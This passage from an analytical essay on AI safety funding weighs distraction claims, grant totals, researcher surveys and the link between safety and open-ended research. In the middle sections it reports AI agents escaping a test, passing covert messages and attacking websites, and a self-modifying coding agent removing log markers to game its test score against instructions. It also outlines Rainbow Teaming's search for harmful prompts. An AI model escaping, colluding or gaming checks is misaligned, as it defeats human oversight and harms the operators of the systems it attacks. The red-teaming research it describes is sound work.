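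The headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could easily be due to chance. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

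In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if none of the effects were real. After a correction for the number of tests, the drop narrowly failed to reach significance, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. The evidence therefore counts against a large or consistent distraction effect, but the paper's title is more definite than its results.

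The experiments can't show how funders behave. A participant can rate both kinds of harm 8 out of 10, but if an official has £10 million, spending more on one leaves less for the other. She might worry about discrimination as much as ever and still move money to safety because ministers keep asking her about extinction. Reading five headlines also differs from following years of coverage, and a sample of the public includes few people who award grants.

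*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as people, draws a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not simply distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

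Talk of extinction has reached institutions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that a speech to the European Parliament repeated an extinction warning from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. About a year later, the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent advocate of safety research, to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. He is also one of the most cited researchers in AI, so the Commission might have chosen him even without the talk of extinction.

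*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* gives a common reply to the distraction argument, that someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI may become more willing to worry about others. The paper counts are at least compatible with this, since the number of ethics papers kept rising while the number of safety papers grew much faster. Money for safety also might not otherwise have gone to ethics. Coefficient Giving's main donors have given more to global health than to any other cause, so they might well spend a dollar taken from AI safety on malaria nets.

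Donors may also influence the press. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that three wealthy donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, made hundreds of existential-risk organisations possible, and that journalists seldom mention this. If those organisations generate news stories, coverage and grants could rise together because the same donors paid for both.

### What followed the break-ins of 2026

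The agent break-ins of July to September 2026 gave the press events to report instead of predictions. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* reports that the agents had been leaving each other messages since May and that members of Congress demanded urgent action. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government health website.

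New money followed within weeks. The largest public example is a British package announced in late October. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. It is unclear how much will pay for outside research, because the institute also tests models itself.

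The news agency AFP, which wrote the story, mentions the break-ins as background. The government statement it quotes refers to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats" and the economic benefits that depend on resisting them. It doesn't mention the break-ins, though officials may well have had them in mind.

UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* lists £415 million for the institute, cyber defence and protection against biological threats. The other items come to £206 million and include a chip design academy, investment in British robotics companies and money for regional mayors, so about a third of the total has little to do with countering threats.

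The dates can also mislead readers into thinking the UK funding was a response to website shutdowns. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* dates the UK government's statement to the next day, but a government can hardly design a £600 million package overnight.

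In February, the UK government promised to open a second round of the Alignment Project in the summer of 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the round had opened then, it would have looked like a response to the attack on Hugging Face, even though the government had already promised it.

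In two smaller stories, as in the British one, a reporter makes the connection. Texas Public Radio's *New funding supports AI safety research and training at UT San Antonio* (2026) mentions the Australian break-in alongside a $500,000 NSF grant to teach about 1,000 students a year to find security flaws in AI-written code. Grant panels usually take months, so the applicants may well have written their proposal before anyone had heard of the incident. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* also mentions rogue agents, but it quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, only as saying that capability and safety must advance together.

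Private donors can act faster than governments. Coefficient Giving made unusually large safety commitments in August, the month after the Hugging Face attack, and it approves some grants quickly enough to have responded by then. But it was already expanding, so the August total alone isn't enough to tell how much it would have committed without the attack.

A proper test would compare funding before and after July 2026 for agent security and for safety subjects that the break-ins didn't affect. It would also have to account for any growth in agent security that had already begun. None of the studies of AI news described here examines whether coverage affects grants, so the size of any effect on research budgets remains unmeasured.

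### News about open-ended AI

Recent news about open-ended AI has mostly been about large investments. Reporters wrote about Recursive, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop when they raised money, so in these cases the funding came before the publicity. The studies of AI news have no category for open-endedness, so they can't show how much coverage it gets overall.

Such stories could still affect careers. Jeff Dean's reputation and the prospect of high pay probably attracted many of Discovery Loop's early applicants, but they had to hear about the company first. A university group that evolves digital creatures has no billion-dollar funding round to announce, so students are less likely to read about it in the news.

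Open-ended research may also benefit from concern about safety. Nvidia has pledged $50 million a year in computing power for five years to recipients including BOLD, the British laboratory for open-ended learning. The reports don't give BOLD's share, and the programme concentrates on the security of AI models and the safety of robots. But a laboratory that struggles to get computing power for open-ended work might find it easier to request computing power to make that work safe.

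## Whether safety research gets a disproportionate share

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, committed $351 million to the subject. This was roughly a third of what it gave to all causes, but less than a thousandth of what four technology companies plan to spend on data centres and other equipment in 2026. Critics who cite the first share and supporters who cite the second are both using accurate figures, but they are comparing safety funding with different totals.

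### Safety grants and company spending

Coefficient Giving and the four smaller donors with known or estimated figures gave or promised about $485 million in 2025, nearly all of it for AI safety. The most quoted ratios compare sums like this with companies' capital spending, which pays for lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to spend 77 percent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. The planned $725 billion is nearly $1,500 for every dollar from the safety donors.

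The ratio is a poor guide to research priorities because the companies use much of the equipment to answer customers' questions, run their websites or store their files. They also rent some of it to AI laboratories, which use part of it for safety research, so the same work can be counted on both sides of the comparison.

The equipment also lasts for years, while a grant for a year's salaries is spent within the year. Suppose, with invented figures, that the equipment lasts five years and a fifth of it serves AI research. A year's research use would then account for $29 billion of the $725 billion purchase, and the $485 million in grants would equal 1.7 percent of that amount, instead of 0.07 percent of the whole purchase. The two totals also cover different years. The same five donors' plans and forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.5 billion, three times their 2025 total.

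Research spending is a better base, though large technology companies rarely report how much of theirs goes to AI. OpenAI's spending is easier to use because AI is its whole business. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. Doubling this gives a rough figure for the full year.

| Comparison base | Amount | Safety grants of 2025 as a share |
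|---|---|---|
| Money raised by Recursive and Inherent, 2026 | $0.7B | 69% |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 (first half doubled) | $13.4B | 3.6% |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2025 | $410B | 0.12% |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $725B | 0.07% |

The grants look small beside even one company's research budget, but companies also fund safety research, and leaving that out understates safety's share. Anthropic reported that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of 2026. If OpenAI had spent 6 percent of its 2025 research budget on safety, it would have spent about $800 million, more than the five donors gave combined. OpenAI's real figure may be very different. Counting all training on human preferences as safety research, however, would greatly overstate safety's share.

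Testing the claim that safety takes money from open-ended research calls for a direct comparison of the two fields. Recursive and Inherent, the two start-ups that explicitly base their plans on open-ended methods, together raised $700 million in 2026, more than safety donors gave in 2025. That money may have to last several years, though. Spread over three years, it would be about $233 million a year, or roughly half of one year's safety grants.

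### Safety's share of papers

About one in twelve papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026 concerned safety. Someone worried about catastrophe would count only those on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. If 2026 had the same mix of subjects as the whole period, such papers made up less than 0.4 percent of all papers that year.

Safety research can have a larger share of papers than of funding because some papers cost far more to produce than others. A student can test a few hundred prompts on an existing model and publish the result, while a company may spend many millions training a new model and describe it in a single report.

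Secrecy can also raise safety's share of papers. Suppose a conference accepts 1,200 papers, of which 100 are about safety. If companies withhold 200 capabilities papers, safety's share rises from 8.3 to 10 percent, even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed. Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of their best methods secret, so the published share probably overstates safety's share of all AI research.

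### What researchers say they want

AI researchers have said fairly consistently in surveys that they want more safety research. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. It asks them how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, with five answers from "much less" to "much more".

| Survey taken in | Replies | Response rate | "More" or "much more" |
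|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 72% |

The big rise in support, 20 percentage points, had already happened when AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) collected its answers between June and August of that year, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AI Impacts published the latest survey results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers date from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. Since then, Coefficient Giving has doubled its yearly safety commitments, and safety's share of conference papers has roughly doubled. Researchers who wanted more safety research in 2024 may now think there is enough.

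The low response rate is a weakness, but it probably can't overturn the majority. Suppose researchers who want more safety research were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. The true share would then be:

(72 / 2) / (72 / 2 + 28) = 36 / 64 ≈ 56%

To bring it down to half, they would have to be about 2.6 times as likely to reply. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics have underestimated how robust the surveys are. However, according to Portfolio, the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

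A more serious limitation is that respondents did not have to say how much more safety research they wanted or what society should cut to pay for it. Someone who wanted 5 percent more and someone who wanted ten times as much could both answer "more". Many respondents might also have said "more" if Grace had asked about robotics, mathematics or open-endedness.

Respondents may also have understood safety differently from the donors. The definition in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than increasing its capabilities, and the examples included work on both bias and long-term existential risk. In the latest round, Portfolio reports, 83 percent thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Some of the 72 percent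 would therefore have been asking for what others call AI ethics research.

Respondents also disagreed about what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34 percent choosing faster than now, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. Yet the median respondent put the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. Some researchers evidently want both faster progress and more safety research.

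Small changes in wording can greatly change the results of these surveys. The researchers' median date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation. The survey results clearly show that most respondents thought safety deserved more attention in 2024, but they are not a sound basis for working out a budget.

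A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) covered a wider range of subjects. The association's panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote a report on the future of AI research that covers 17 topics, including the diversity of research approaches. The survey had 475 respondents, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). About 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a forum post about the results.

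Van der Weij reports that 76 percent of these respondents thought scaling up current methods, the dominant approach, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the 2026 models appeared, so some may have changed their minds. Their prediction also concerns only one method, so it doesn't show which alternative deserves funding.

One survey question bears more closely on open-ended research. AAAI (2025) asked whether artificial evolution was a promising route to embodied AI, which perceives and acts through a physical body such as a robot's. Thirty-five percent agreed or strongly agreed. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31 percent chose this one, so about 50 people agreed. In the chapter on ethics and safety, 57.86 percent were concerned about a lack of resources for AI ethics research. That figure is less precise than its decimals imply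 because respondents were self-selected, but it supports the ethics camp's view that its field is short of money.

### How to tell whether a share is too large

Under economists' marginal-value rule, a budget is well divided when the last dollar spent in each field does the same amount of good. If it does more good in one field than in another, the funder should move money to that field until the difference disappears. The rule doesn't depend on safety's share of the total.

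Suppose a field that receives x million dollars produces this much good:

good = a × ln(x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as x grows, and a is a weight for how valuable the field's growth is. Each 1 percent increase in the field's funding then adds about the same amount of good, a/100, while the last million dollars adds about a/x.

Now divide $100 million between safety and everything else in two imaginary worlds.

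| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's money | $5M | $60M |
| Safety's weight | 1 | 4 |
| Weight of everything else | 49 | 1 |
| Good from safety's last $1M | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Good from the last $1M elsewhere | 0.52 | 0.025 |
| Best share for safety | 2% | 80% |

With this formula, the best share for safety is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. In World 1 that is 1/50, or 2 percent, so the 5 percent safety gets is too much, and its last million would do more than twice as much good elsewhere. In World 2 safety gets 60 percent and should get more.

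Nobody has measured the real weights, which depend on how likely and how bad the dangers are, whether research can reduce them, and whether there are enough good people to hire. But the formula helps show where people disagree. If all safety funding had doubled in 2025, as Coefficient Giving's did, and the weight had stayed the same, the last dollar would have done half as much good as a year earlier. If AI had also become twice as dangerous, or useful safety research twice as easy to do, the last dollar would have done as much good as before. A reasonable person could therefore think that safety research was underfunded in 2023 and has too much money now, without having changed her estimate of the weight.

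The rule also applies within AI safety, where people disagree about it. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* says that disputes over how the safety community was allocating its resources helped prompt the survey. Participants at the event voted heavily for memos that urged more attention to risks from aligned AI, which remain even when a system does what its owners want, such as a small group using an obedient AI to seize power. If those participants are right, the field could do more good by moving money between safety subjects, even if total funding stayed the same.

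### Do safety and open-ended research compete?

Safety research takes money from open-ended research only if the funder would otherwise have supported open-ended research. Most safety donors probably wouldn't have. If Tuna and Moskovitz lost interest in AI, their money would be more likely to go to global health than to artificial worlds. The investors in Recursive want shares that may rise in value, which a grant to a non-profit safety group can't give them.

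Governments are more likely to face a real choice between funding safety research and open-ended research. Britain has put £30 million into BOLD, its laboratory for open-ended learning, and has paid for part of the Alignment Project's £27 million first round. A minister with a fixed research budget could have moved money between the two. The similar amounts suggest that British officials weren't simply favouring safety at BOLD's expense, although the AI Security Institute's later funding increase was far larger than either.

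Safety research and research on open-ended systems compete more directly for people and computing power. Safety fellowships can draw people away from open-ended research, which is a very small field, and two teams can't use the same processor at once. Most of the competition for both resources comes from capabilities research, which has much more money than either field.

Some research serves both fields. *Rainbow Teaming* searches for prompts that make language models misbehave, using a method a little like the restaurant search described by Stanley's colleague. It keeps a grid with one square for each combination of a type of harm, such as fraud, and a style of attack, such as role-play. A language model alters an existing prompt to fit another square, and the new prompt replaces the one already there if it works better.

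Its developers then trained a model to answer such prompts safely. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that describes this as its author's own work, cites it as evidence that data generated with methods inspired by open-endedness can improve a model's safety. Like the restaurant search, this one fills a fixed number of squares, so it isn't fully open-ended. It still shows that a method from the supposedly rival field can suit a safety problem. A donor who wanted to find unforeseen failures would have good reason to fund more searches like it.

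### Controlling systems that keep inventing

People who build open-ended systems have been asking for safety research for years. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone can control such a system's creativity productively and predictably. They argued that artificial life, which has long studied systems that keep innovating, could help answer this, and proposed research questions for the field.

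*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that limits that work early on may stop working as an open-ended system changes, so people have to keep updating them. For example, the makers of a system that invents computer games might try to block violent games by rejecting any that contain weapons. After many generations, the system might produce a game in which players starve each other, and the filter would let it through while still working as written.

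The same paper treats alignment as a different problem for open-ended systems. Researchers usually ask whether people have given a system the right objective and whether the system actually pursues it. An open-ended system's aims can change over time and can emerge from interactions among its agents, tools and surroundings. Safety researchers would therefore have to study how the whole system develops, and they might learn little from testing one agent on one day.

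The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, gives a small example of how this can go wrong. Its developers wanted it to stop inventing the results of software tests it had never run, so they scored it with a program that looked for markers in the agent's records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the developers had instructed it not to. They found this because they kept a record of every change. The experiment was limited and ran in an isolated environment.

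*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) states that the work was never unsafe but that scaled-up versions could be, and calls for much more research on AI safety. The developers had some interest in appearing responsible, but they published the failure in enough detail for critics to use it against them. That makes their call more convincing than a general statement of concern.

Safety research on open-ended systems may be especially easy to neglect. Researchers have to persuade safety donors that these systems will matter soon, and persuade reviewers who favour open-endedness that limits won't make the systems less inventive. If open-ended methods succeed at Clune's company, Recursive, the shortage of research on controlling them will matter much more than it did when the systems were digital creatures in a simulated pond.

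### The case that safety gets too much

Critics who think safety research is over-funded have a better argument if they point to how fast its funding is growing rather than how large it is. Coefficient Giving planned to commit about three times as much in 2026 as the year before, although it was already short of staff time. A team in that position will fund its best ideas first and may then have to either fund weaker ones or leave money unspent. Under the marginal-value rule, even an extremely important field can lack a good use for its next $100 million this year.

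Some grants may also pay for work that companies would have done anyway, such as making chatbots follow instructions. Suppose a donor spends $10 million on such work and companies respond by cutting their own spending on it by $6 million. Total spending rises by only $4 million, and the donor has in effect given the other $6 million to the companies. Similarly, firms in Tsoy's model add less safety data of their own when their supplier provides more.

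Some safety research mainly makes AI more capable. If a project speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems as much as it helps to control them, an extra dollar spent on it may do no good by the donor's own standards. Nobody knows how much of the field is like this, and Ren and colleagues' test of benchmarks can't settle the question.

These points give donors good reason to doubt grants for research with an obvious commercial buyer, and to check what their money would add. They apply much less to work on harms that no customer would notice, and they don't establish that safety research as a whole gets too much funding.

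### The case that safety gets too little

Supporters of more funding can point out that companies have weak financial reasons to prevent the worst accidents. Many experts think such accidents are likely enough to matter. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, two MIT groups surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. Over three anonymous rounds, the experts could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They thought cost-effective precautions would lower all 24 risks, though five would stay above 10 percent.

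The word "catastrophe" covers a lot here. It includes more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The experts were also judging events with hardly any track record. Even so, the lower threshold is enough for a simple calculation. Suppose donors doubled their 2025 grants by adding another $485 million, and this reduced the chance of one $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point. The expected saving would be:

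0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

The additional grants would just about pay for themselves, even without counting deaths or a larger disaster. But the reduction of half a percentage point is an invented figure. Research on the wrong problem would not reduce the chance at all, and a critic can fairly ask for evidence that the grants achieve any reduction.

Even if safety research is short of money, donors are not necessarily the ones who should pay. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* bases an actor's responsibility for a risk on its obligation to act, its ability to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. Companies that build the most powerful systems help create the danger and have the skills to address it. By this standard, they should cover much of any shortfall, through their own budgets or through taxes and fines.

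Advocates of open-ended research could use the same arithmetic to argue that $485 million would be just as good an investment if it raised the chance of a discovery worth $100 billion by half a percentage point. But a company that owns such a discovery can sell it, which is why investors have funded Recursive without philanthropy, whereas preventing a disaster brings in no revenue. That is a good reason for donors and governments to favour safety over commercial open-ended research, but it doesn't apply to a university group that evolves digital creatures to find out what they become, since that group has nothing to sell either.
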